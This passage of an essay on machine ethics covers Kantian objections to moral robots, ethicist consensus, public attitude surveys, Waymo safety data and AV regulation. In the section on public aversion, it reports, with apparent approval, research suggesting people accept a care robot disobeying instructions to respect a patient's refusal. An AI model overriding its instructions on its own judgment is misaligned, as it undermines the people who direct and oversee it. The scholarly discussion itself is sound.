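Agreement on a theory would still not satisfy Ryan Tonkens. His main objection is that the theory must also permit people to build the machine in the first place. He tests this on Kant's ethics, and White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In Kant's theory a moral agent is rational and free, so it must be able to act wrongly.
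2. Machine ethicists want a robot that always acts ethically because its program determines what it does. Such a robot is not free, so it is not a moral agent in Kant's sense.
3. If engineers did manage to build a free one, they would be making it merely as a means to their own ends, which Kant forbids.
4. To treat it as more than a means, they would have to give it rights and a status like those of human beings, which Tonkens assumes they do not want to do.

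Tonkens later applied the same test to virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it shows. He concluded that its tenets also forbid creating virtuous autonomous machines. However, he concedes in a note that nothing so far indicates that the test is impossible to pass, and says his worries do not necessarily apply to machines that only give advice.

White accepts much of this reading of Kant but draws almost the opposite conclusion. He argues that people are morally required to create fully autonomous artificial agents, and must then give human rights to the right kind of machine.

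Neither conclusion matters much for a robot that hands out pills. Such a robot can represent duties and weigh them without being free in Kant's sense, so its makers do not wrong it by using it as a tool. In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson says nobody has to worry about respecting machines' autonomy until they show the qualities of full ethical agents. The Andersons also use Ross's list of duties instead of Kant's theory, and nothing in that list obviously forbids building a care robot.

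Tonkens's demand for consistency is still useful if we apply it to the patient instead of the robot. If a care home installs a robot to respect its residents' choices but doesn't ask them whether they want one, the home violates the principle the robot is meant to uphold.

### Whether agreement makes an answer likely to be right

Suppose five ethicists consider a case with two possible answers, which are equally likely to be right beforehand. Each ethicist picks the right answer 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. When all five agree, their answer is therefore right about 99 percent of the time.

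This result depends heavily on both assumptions. If all five repeat what the same teacher taught them, they are no more reliable together than one of them alone, and the figure drops back to 70 percent. If a shared prejudice makes each of them right only 40 percent of the time, a unanimous answer is wrong about 88 percent of the time.

Nobody can measure an ethicist's success rate, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. But we can test whether irrelevant details affect ethicists' judgement. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people the same dilemmas in different orders. The order influenced the philosophers at least as much as everyone else. This weakens the case for moral expertise a little, although the dilemmas were difficult. A different order seems unlikely to lead an ethicist to approve of taking away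 a disabled person's wheelchair.

Shared prejudice is a more serious worry. Aristotle defended slavery, as did other educated men of his time. People can agree easily when they haven't asked those who would object, which is a reason to include patients in any discussion of care robots.

Susan Anderson could reply that ordinary opinion is worse. She tells interviewers that machines should not copy all human values, since humans are prone to unethical behaviour, and that "we can do better". But even if most people's habits are a poor guide, academics' habits may be too, so her point supports careful reflection more than any particular profession.

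### Who may impose the answer

Even a reliable expert does not automatically have the right to be obeyed. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that experts do have this right the "expert/boss fallacy".

How much authority the ethicists need depends on how people use their agreement. The Andersons treat disagreement as a veto: a robot may not act alone where ethicists are divided. This requires little authority because nobody has to obey the ethicists, although people who wanted the robot have to go without it. Treating agreement as a mandate requires much more, because the robot then treats people in ways that the ethicists approve of but those people may not.

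This problem is less serious in medicine, because ethicists widely agree that a competent patient may refuse treatment, which gives her a say in the decision. A pedestrian has no such say in how a stranger's self-driving car responds to her, and someone waiting for an ambulance has no say in whether a machine sends it elsewhere.

### Other ways to choose a robot's principles

One alternative is to survey the public. This includes more of the people the robots will affect, but respondents give up nothing by answering, and most will have thought about the question for less than a minute.

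In a democratic decision, unlike a poll, legislators can hear evidence, publish a rule, protect minorities from it and change it later, and voters can remove them. This is a good way to set limits, such as which patients' data a robot may pass on, but a parliament cannot debate each case in which a patient misses a pill.

A third possibility is to let each user choose the robot's settings. This makes sense when the consequences fall mainly on the user, but much less when they fall on others. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), cite a 2016 finding that people want a self-driving car to save the most people, unless they are the driver, in which case they want it to save them. Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose the settings, and say that this concerns how to build moral machines, not whether to build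 them. But the two questions are hard to separate, because if nobody has the right to choose a setting for everyone else, that is a reason not to build a machine that needs one.

Finally, designers who are unsure which ethical view is right could have the robot take several into account. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord develop this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In its simplest form, the robot scores how good or bad an action is under each view, multiplies each score by how likely that view is to be right, and adds up the results.

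This can give a different answer from a vote. Suppose a man has skipped a tablet and told his robot not to tell his doctor. Telling the doctor is 1 point better than keeping quiet on a view that puts health first, but 3 points worse on a view that puts privacy first, because it betrays a confidence. Suppose also that 60 percent of the public hold the health view and 40 percent the privacy view, and that the designers consider the views 60 and 40 percent likely to be right.

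Under a majority vote, the robot informs the doctor. Under the moral uncertainty approach, informing the doctor scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the robot keeps quiet. The vote reflects how many people hold each view but not how much is at stake according to each.

The weakness of the calculation is the number 3, because neither view includes a way to convert its points into the other's. If the designers had chosen 1 instead, the total would be +0.2 and the robot would inform the doctor. The choice of scale is therefore part of the ethical decision, but few people will notice it. The man's own setting gives a clear answer without such a conversion, and since the risk is mostly his, it seems the best guide here as long as he is competent.

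In close calls, Michael Anderson would have the machine choose either action when time runs out. He recalls a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made to Susan Anderson: "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." Choosing either action is fine when the duties are nearly balanced, but not when two groups of people each feel certain that the other is badly wrong.

### The Moral Machine

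*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, is the largest attempt to find out what the public wants from ethical machines. Visitors to the researchers' website saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose between two outcomes, such as hitting three elderly pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing a young passenger. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

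The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People in much of the world shared these preferences, but their strength varied. Countries fell into three broad groups, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which includes Japan and several mainly Muslim countries. The Southern group, which includes much of Latin America, had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in more individualistic countries cared more about the number of lives, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

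The visitors were volunteers with internet access, and young men were overrepresented, so the results do not show what each country's population thinks. The survey also forced visitors to choose, with no option to treat everyone equally. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, a 2020 comment in *Nature* by two psychologists, argued that people mostly want cars to treat everyone equally when a survey offers that option. A preference for the young that appears only when equal treatment is not an option is a poor basis for a rule.

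A more basic objection is that popularity does not make a rule right. Visitors to the site also tended to spare people of high status over homeless people, and it is hard to imagine an ethicist defending that. A German government commission on automated driving had already rejected any distinction by personal features such as age, which would rule out one of the three most popular preferences in the experiment.

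Awad and colleagues argue that even a rule all ethicists accepted would be useless if the public disliked it so much that people refused to use self-driving cars. They conclude that policymakers should know where the public is likely to object, if only to explain themselves better, but they do not propose that the majority should simply decide. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it treats public opinion as a practical limit on which rules will work and leaves open which rule is right.

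### What people accept

Bigman and Gray asked a question that the Moral Machine skips, which is whether people want machines to make such decisions at all. For each of their first four studies they recruited about 240 people from the United States and Canada online. Half of them read about a human making a decision and half about a machine. They then rated how permissible it was for that human or machine to decide, from 1 to 5:

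| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The machine scored lower than the human every time, even when both made the same decision with the same result. Later studies in the series found this aversion to machines even when the outcome was good. But the human doctor and officer also scored slightly below the middle of the scale, so people were not enthusiastic about anyone making those decisions.

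Some of the wording favoured the humans. In the surgery and drone studies, participants read that the human had a great capacity for compassion and that the machine totally lacked it. The parole study included no such description and still found a large gap, so the wording cannot fully explain it.

Bigman and Gray think that people object partly because machines seem unable to think fully or to feel. Participants who saw less of a mind in the decision-maker also found its decisions less permissible. But making a machine seem more capable of feeling did not reduce the aversion, which does not fit this explanation well. People were more willing to accept a machine that only advised a human. They were also more willing to accept one with greater expertise than a human, but only when the researchers made its advantage especially obvious.

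These were mostly decisions about death or prison. *Machine Morality*, an article in the University of North Carolina's Endeavors, reports that Gray thinks morality is about harm to people, while other psychologists believe it has several foundations. A robot that lectures a patient or pretends to love her may bother people for quite different reasons.

Later research supports the general finding but complicates it. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett report four studies with 2,604 participants in total. People trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, and they distrusted advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice. In the Moral Machine, by contrast, people strongly preferred to save more lives. Perhaps they want that result in a crash but don't want to confide in an adviser who decides by counting lives.

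The aversion also varies with details unrelated to the quality of a decision. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) found in *Moral Uncanny Valley* that a robot's appearance changes how people judge its moral choices. In at least one situation, people may even prefer the machine. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* discusses research by Laakasuo which suggests that people find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey to respect a patient's autonomy. The institute adds the caveat "if this finding is reliable". If it is, the public might be quite comfortable with a robot that disobeys instructions to respect a patient's refusal.

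### What makes a use of AI acceptable

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 ways to use or treat AI. The 589 participants matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person rated 12 of the items from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so each item received about 70 ratings. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

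Participants also ticked which of five descriptions applied to each use: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Together, the five descriptions predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in the average ratings of the 100 uses, compared with 69.6 percent for risk and benefit alone.

The higher figure needs some care because it concerns averages, which hide most disagreement between individuals. The same people also supplied the descriptions and the ratings, so someone who disliked a use might have ticked "risky" to match. To test for this, Eriksson and colleagues recalculated the descriptions so that people who accepted a use and people who rejected it counted equally. The five qualities then predicted 46.6 percent, which is still substantial.

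Benefit mattered most for personal uses, while people's belief that accountability would suffer mattered more for uses by organisations. A hospital that wants patients to accept a robot would therefore do well to tell them who is responsible for its mistakes, as well as how helpful it is.

People who had used a given kind of AI also tended to find it more acceptable. Using it may make people more accepting, but people who already approve of it are also more likely to try it, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

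### Language models as moral advisers

People may rate a machine's moral advice highly when they judge only the advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from the language model GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

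This does not show that the model is better at ethics. The judges were members of the public, who may prefer a warm and tidy answer, and one columnist cannot represent a whole profession. He also writes to interest newspaper readers, which is a different task from telling a nurse what to do. To test the Andersons' condition, researchers would need to check whether a model gives the answers that many ethicists independently agree on, and whether it still gives them when someone rewords the question.

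The result makes it harder to attribute the aversion to the quality of machines' moral reasoning, because people can like what a machine recommends and still not want it to decide.

### Whether aversion is a reason or an obstacle

Some features of machine decisions that people dislike would be problems even if nobody disliked them. If using a robot makes it impossible to hold anyone accountable for a patient's death, that is a reason not to use it, and the survey shows only that the public has noticed the problem. Other dislikes are only obstacles to acceptance, such as when patients reject a robot because of its eerie face, which the manufacturer can change.

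The feeling that a machine without a mind should not make decisions about people is harder to classify. It identifies a real defect if a good decision requires the decision-maker to understand what is at stake. But if only what happens to the patient matters, the feeling is a prejudice that could lead to deaths, and those who would otherwise have survived have a strong complaint against everyone who gave in to it.

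A person's aversion can matter even if it rests on a mistake. A competent woman may refuse a medicine for a bad reason, and her doctor should still respect the refusal. Similarly, if she does not want a robot to decide when to call her nurse, that is a reason not to let it decide for her, but not a reason to take the robot away from the man next door who likes it. A care home can accommodate both if it keeps enough staff for the residents who say no.

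Roads are different because nobody can opt out of other people's cars. A pedestrian who objects to self-driving cars has to share the street with them or stay at home, and her neighbour's enthusiasm does not count as her consent. Somebody therefore has to decide for everyone, and a legislature that has heard from both ethicists and pedestrians has a better claim to do so than the ethicists or a website.

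## Self-driving cars and the standard of being safer than people

A legislature that decides for everyone on the road needs a standard for letting driverless cars onto it. The most popular candidate is that a car may drive itself once it does less harm than the people it replaces. The argument runs as follows:

1. People will go on travelling by road, and human drivers kill and injure many of them.
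2. A driverless car does less harm than human drivers would do on the same journeys.
3. If so, letting it drive means that fewer people die or get hurt.
4. It is permissible to let a machine do a job if fewer people die or get hurt as a result.
5. So the car may drive, even though its software will sometimes make ethically consequential decisions.

This argument does not depend on how the car reaches its decisions. A neural network with no explicit principles would meet the standard if it crashed rarely enough. The Andersons normally require explicit principles, but Susan Anderson's exception for driverless cars relies on much the same reasoning about harm. It is surprisingly difficult to establish statistically whether a car does less harm, and doing so would still leave the ethical question of whether less harm is enough.

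### Which drivers, which roads, which crashes

A standard of being safer than human drivers can refer to average drivers or careful ones. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. Suppose such people drive 10 percent of all miles and cause 40 percent of the crashes. Everyone else then drives 90 percent of the miles and causes 60 percent of the crashes, so their crash rate is two-thirds of the average. A driverless car with 10 percent fewer crashes per mile than average would meet the standard for average drivers, but it would still have about 35 percent more crashes per mile than sober, attentive drivers.

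Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, consider both comparisons legitimate, but warn that a car with a lower crash rate than human drivers is not necessarily safe. A Streetsblog USA (2026) headline calls the bar set by human drivers "way too low". Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American highway safety officials, makes the opposite complaint in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying that people have expected these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting what human drivers do. Both complaints can be fair, since a society can be too tolerant of bad drivers and too strict with machines.

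A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers also needs similar roads, because city streets have more junctions and pedestrians than motorways, and some districts are far more dangerous than others. A driverless taxi may also replace a bus ride instead of a car journey, which adds a car to the road. Teoh and colleagues point out that this extra traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit.

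The hardest part of comparing self-driving cars with human drivers is deciding what counts as a crash. Until 2025, American rules required companies to report even a car that scraped its underside while entering a car park. But about half of all crashes by human drivers, and a third of those with injuries, never reach the police, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Comparing raw counts would therefore make self-driving cars look much worse than they are. The IIHS is the research institute of American car insurers, and Teoh and his co-authors did their study there.

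### How many miles it takes to see a difference in deaths

People care most about deaths, but fatal crashes are so rare that a record without one can be very weak evidence of safety. In the cities they studied, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 cases of a human driver being in a fatal crash over about 222 billion miles, or one case per 45 million miles or so. The driverless taxis in the study covered 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

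At the human rate, 50 million miles would bring an average of 50 ÷ 45, or about 1.1, fatal crashes. A fleet no safer than people would therefore still have had about a 33 percent chance (e^(−1.1)) of the same record of no fatal crashes.

For that chance to fall to 5 percent, the expected number of fatal crashes has to reach about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. This takes roughly 136 million miles. A single fatal crash, even one that somebody else caused, raises the requirement to about 215 million. If the cars have only 10 percent fewer fatal crashes than people, a similar calculation gives more than ten billion miles.

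Kalra and Paddock reached the same conclusion in *Driving to Safety*, before driverless taxis were a business. They estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, so test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before their release. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they started from the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the calculation above gives 275 million miles without a death.

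### The record of driverless taxis

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be detected sooner. Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, because other American operators do not publish the mileage needed for a comparison.

Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities through the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 percent, and those that injured cyclists by 86 percent. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions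 de miles* reports 55 fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, a reduction of 95 percent, which implies that Waymo had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Clubic adds that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

Waymo calculated these figures itself. Its staff also published a study of the first 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo reports that the study found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists, and 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists.

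Teoh and colleagues provide the best independent check, although their study is a preprint that a journal has yet to accept. They read 736 crash reports from several companies and asked of each whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22 percent passed, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. They compared these 64 crashes with police data on human drivers from 2021 to 2024:

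| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Waymo car hits the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another car hits the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

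A ratio of 0.32 means 68 percent fewer crashes per mile. Where the confidence interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference. The overall results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but three crashes with cyclists are too few to support a conclusion either way. Waymo's own count is larger and more informative. By December 2025, the company had recorded 7 crashes that injured cyclists, against an expected 46.

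### What critics question in the figures

The human benchmark is the weakest part of these comparisons. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people have 7.47 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its taxis drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used police data for the whole urban area. Waymo's figures show 90 percent fewer injury crashes for its cars in San Francisco, and theirs show 76 percent fewer. If Waymo dropped its correction for unreported injury crashes, the latest human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and the reduction from 82 to 74 percent. These changes are large, but the cars still have fewer injury crashes than people under all of these benchmarks.

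Empty cars also make the safety record look better, because a taxi without passengers has fewer people in it to hurt. Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that covers every American operator, reports that the share of crashes that injured somebody was 66 percent for human drivers, 28 percent for driverless cars and 44 percent for driverless cars with someone inside. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. Putting fewer people at risk still benefits the public, but it doesn't show that the software drives better.

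Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that the comparison sets new cars full of costly sensors against an average that includes old cars, and that automatic emergency braking may explain much of the result. The objection is reasonable, and researchers have tested it with insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern assistance systems, so newer cars explain very little of the reduction.

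Jang raises the less familiar problem that the companies write the crash reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that read only the written accounts reached the same conclusion in 7 of those crashes, even though it was instructed to go by the geometry alone. Researchers who rely on these accounts could easily absorb the company's view of who hit whom.

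Finally, the results apply only to one company in particular places. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes Waymo's own caveats that it hardly ever snows in these cities and that the comparison does not adjust for time of day. Other companies have done worse, so Waymo's good record does not justify allowing a newcomer's cars on the road. In two programmes that have since ended, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a woman in 2023 after another vehicle had thrown her into its path.

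### Failures that the averages miss

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that dashboards that show totals can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases. Waymo's behaviour around school buses is an example. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, since children may be crossing. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses, once while a student was still in the road.

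Nobody was hurt in the incidents involving Waymo cars and school buses, so they don't appear in the injury rates. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix the problem. But most of the incidents came after the fix, and in November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes the company's reply that it has had no citations since March.

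Other recalls followed in 2026:

- In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars that might slow down for a flooded road but then drive into it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* describes one that did so on a 40 mph road with nobody inside.
- In June it recalled 3,871 cars after at least 13 had entered closed sections of freeway, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports.
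- In November California barred its cars from freeways after more incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that a further recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision.

Self-driving software that avoids hundreds of ordinary crashes at intersections also makes mistakes that sober people rarely make, such as driving into a building site or past a child getting off a bus. Every car in the fleet is liable to make these mistakes. The average crash rate still has more effect on how many people end up in hospital, but a good average is no reason to stop looking for such faults.

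### Whether to wait for better cars

If driverless cars will one day be far safer than human drivers, governments could wait until then to allow them. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND published *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. They modeled the consequences of allowing the cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and of waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They compared these policies in each of 500 scenarios, which differed in how the cars arrive, spread and improve.

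In nearly every scenario, introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain at thousands of American lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Over the long run, waiting saved no lives in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

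RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in one year. If cars that are 10 percent safer did a tenth of all the driving, they would prevent about 352 deaths a year (35,200 × 0.1 × 0.1), or only about 10,500 over 30 years. The rest of the lives saved in such large estimates must come later, once self-driving cars are both common and much safer.

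The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are in use. This is plausible, because rare situations turn up only on real roads. But if simulation and supervised testing taught the developers just as much, far fewer people would die because of the wait. An early disaster could also turn the public against the technology, as happened to Cruise. Confirming that a car was 10 percent safer in terms of deaths would take about 50 years, even with a fleet that added 50 million miles every quarter, as Waymo's now does. A government that adopted the 10 percent policy would in practice be relying on injury data, simulations and the company's own assurances.

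In its present cities, Waymo mostly no longer faces the choice that Kalra and Groves modelled because, at least for injury crashes, its 82 percent reduction already exceeds their 75 percent mark. The choice still applies to new companies and to places with snow.

### Different victims

A standard that compares only total deaths ignores who dies. Imagine a city where human drivers kill 70 people in cars and 30 pedestrians each year, and driverless cars would kill 20 people in cars and 40 pedestrians. Deaths would fall from 100 to 60, so driverless cars would meet the standard. But pedestrians would be in more danger, and they could reasonably object that it is wrong to make them less safe to protect people who chose to ride.

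The available data show some of the largest reductions in harm among pedestrians, but pedestrians are a broad group. Children who take the school bus in Austin may have faced a danger from Waymo's cars that few human drivers posed, while office workers at a crossing became much safer. A better version of the standard would require that no identifiable group ends up at greater risk. Regulators can check this only if companies publish data for each group as well as totals.

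Another objection is that saving some people does not give anyone permission to harm others. A surgeon who has saved nine patients may not be careless with the tenth. Defenders of the standard can answer that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If driverless cars lower everybody's risk, everybody has a reason to accept them beforehand, including the people they later harm. People accept vaccines with rare side effects for the same reason.

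That answer does not cover known defects. Once a company knows that its cars pass school buses, the children at risk are no longer unknown. A low average rate of harm can justify letting the cars onto the road, but each avoidable harm still needs its own justification, and the average does not excuse leaving a fault in place when the company can repair it. American recalls already work this way, since the regulator asks whether a car has a dangerous defect, not whether the fleet is safer than people overall.

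### The unavoidable crash

Much of the public debate concerns a different problem, in which a crash is certain and the car must choose whom to harm. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys of Americans on this problem. In one, 76 percent of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

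Respondents were much keener to own a car that would protect them and their families than one that would sacrifice its passengers, and they disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that if driverless cars are safer overall, a law requiring them to sacrifice passengers could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying them.

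People gave these answers about imaginary purchases, and taxi passengers do not buy the car they ride in. Still, the surveys show a real conflict, because each person is best off if everyone else's car minimises deaths and their own protects them. The later Moral Machine experiment did not include questions about what people would buy.

Critics think the trolley problem is a misleading model for self-driving cars. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), point out that the trolley problem stipulates exactly who will die, whereas a car's software has only probabilities. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), argue that such dilemmas are rare and that a car could hardly recognise one, or act on it if it did. A car with enough time and grip to choose between two victims can usually brake instead.

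The closest real case so far supports them. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, as reported by Motor1, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Investigators are still examining the crash, but the obvious ethical question is whether the car should have been driving at 17 mph past a school with its view blocked, and answering it doesn't require a theory of whom to sacrifice.

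Self-driving cars still raise ethical questions despite the critics' objections. A car constantly adjusts its speed and its distance from others, and each adjustment shifts a little risk from one person to another.

### Sharing out risk in ordinary driving

Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich propose a way to make those choices openly in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021). For each path that the car could take, the software estimates every person's risk:

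risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

It then gives the path a cost, which in simplified form is

cost = a × (sum of everyone's risks) + b × (differences between their risks) + c × (worst harm anyone could suffer)

and the car takes the path with the lowest cost. The weights a, b and c express how much the designers care about total risk, about equality, and about the person who could fare worst.

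Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road with a concrete barrier on the far side. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, a collision would rate 0.5 for the cyclist, while scraping the barrier would rate 0.1 for the passenger.

| Path | Chance of hitting cyclist (per million) | Cyclist's risk | Chance of hitting barrier (per million) | Passenger's risk | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
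| Close to the cyclist | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Close to the barrier | 7 | 3.5 | 35 | 3.5 | 7 | 0 |

The worst possible harm is the same on both paths, so c makes no difference here. If the designers care only about total risk, the car passes close to the cyclist, because 6 is less than 7. If they give equality the same weight as total risk, the close path scores 10 (6 + 4) and the other scores 7, so the car keeps its distance. The car keeps its distance whenever b is more than a quarter of a.

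In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp added two principles: people who create a danger should bear more of it, and no path may expose anyone to more than a maximum acceptable risk. They tested the method in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The tests show that a computer can run it, but they don't show how it would perform on a real street with imperfect sensors.

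This kind of machine ethics is more useful than a rule about whom to hit, because it applies on every journey and anyone can inspect the weights. But the formula does not determine what the weights should be. It also treats harm as a single number, such as 0.5 for the cyclist, and she might reasonably ask who chose it.

### Rules in Germany and Britain

In 2017 Germany became the first country to have official ethical rules for self-driving cars, when an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published 20 of them. The commission accepted the safer-than-people standard as a minimum, saying that automated driving should be licensed only if it promised less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". It gave human life priority over animals and property, and for unavoidable crashes it prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features or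 offsetting victims against one another. The commission said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, but that people who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who do not.

That last rule would forbid a car from hitting a bystander on the pavement to save its passengers. It is hard to reconcile with the wishes of respondents who would buy only a car that puts them first. The commission also thought that real dilemmas depend too much on the situation for anyone to program an indisputable answer in advance.

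A German law of July 2021 made part of this binding. It lets cars drive without a human driver in officially approved areas, with a technical supervisor who can switch the car off remotely. The car must have a system that avoids and reduces harm and puts human life first. If danger to one life or another is unavoidable, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The government issued the detailed technical rules in 2022, but few driverless cars have followed. In 2025 Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA was still testing its self-driving minibuses in Hamburg with safety drivers on board.

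Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the safety of the average driver. The government must write safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make the roads safer overall. A car therefore does not meet the standard if it is safer than average only because the average includes drunk drivers. The Act does not specify how to measure the safety of careful and competent drivers, and police crash records are a poor guide because they do not separate careful drivers from others.

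The Act also creates a licensing system, gives inspectors power to investigate incidents, and makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. Most of it needs further regulations before it can work. In June 2025, while it was collecting evidence for the safety principles, the Department for Transport announced that companies could run small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. It also said it would bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

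## Whether a machine can decide for the right reasons

Some philosophers doubt that anyone should leave life-and-death decisions to a machine, even one that always chose the right act, because it wouldn't understand why the act was right. A car that brakes for a child, for example, has no idea why it would be terrible to hit her.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections of this kind to autonomous weapons. They were looking for objections that better sensors and software could never remove. One of them is that moral judgement does not reduce to rules:

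1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can write that judgement down as a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can write it down like that.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Deciding whom to kill in war requires moral judgement.
5. So people should not leave that decision to a machine.

The other objection would still apply if somebody did manage to write the rules:

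1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all, because that takes mental states such as beliefs and desires.
3. So a machine cannot kill for the right reasons.
4. So there is a strong moral reason not to let it decide whom to kill.

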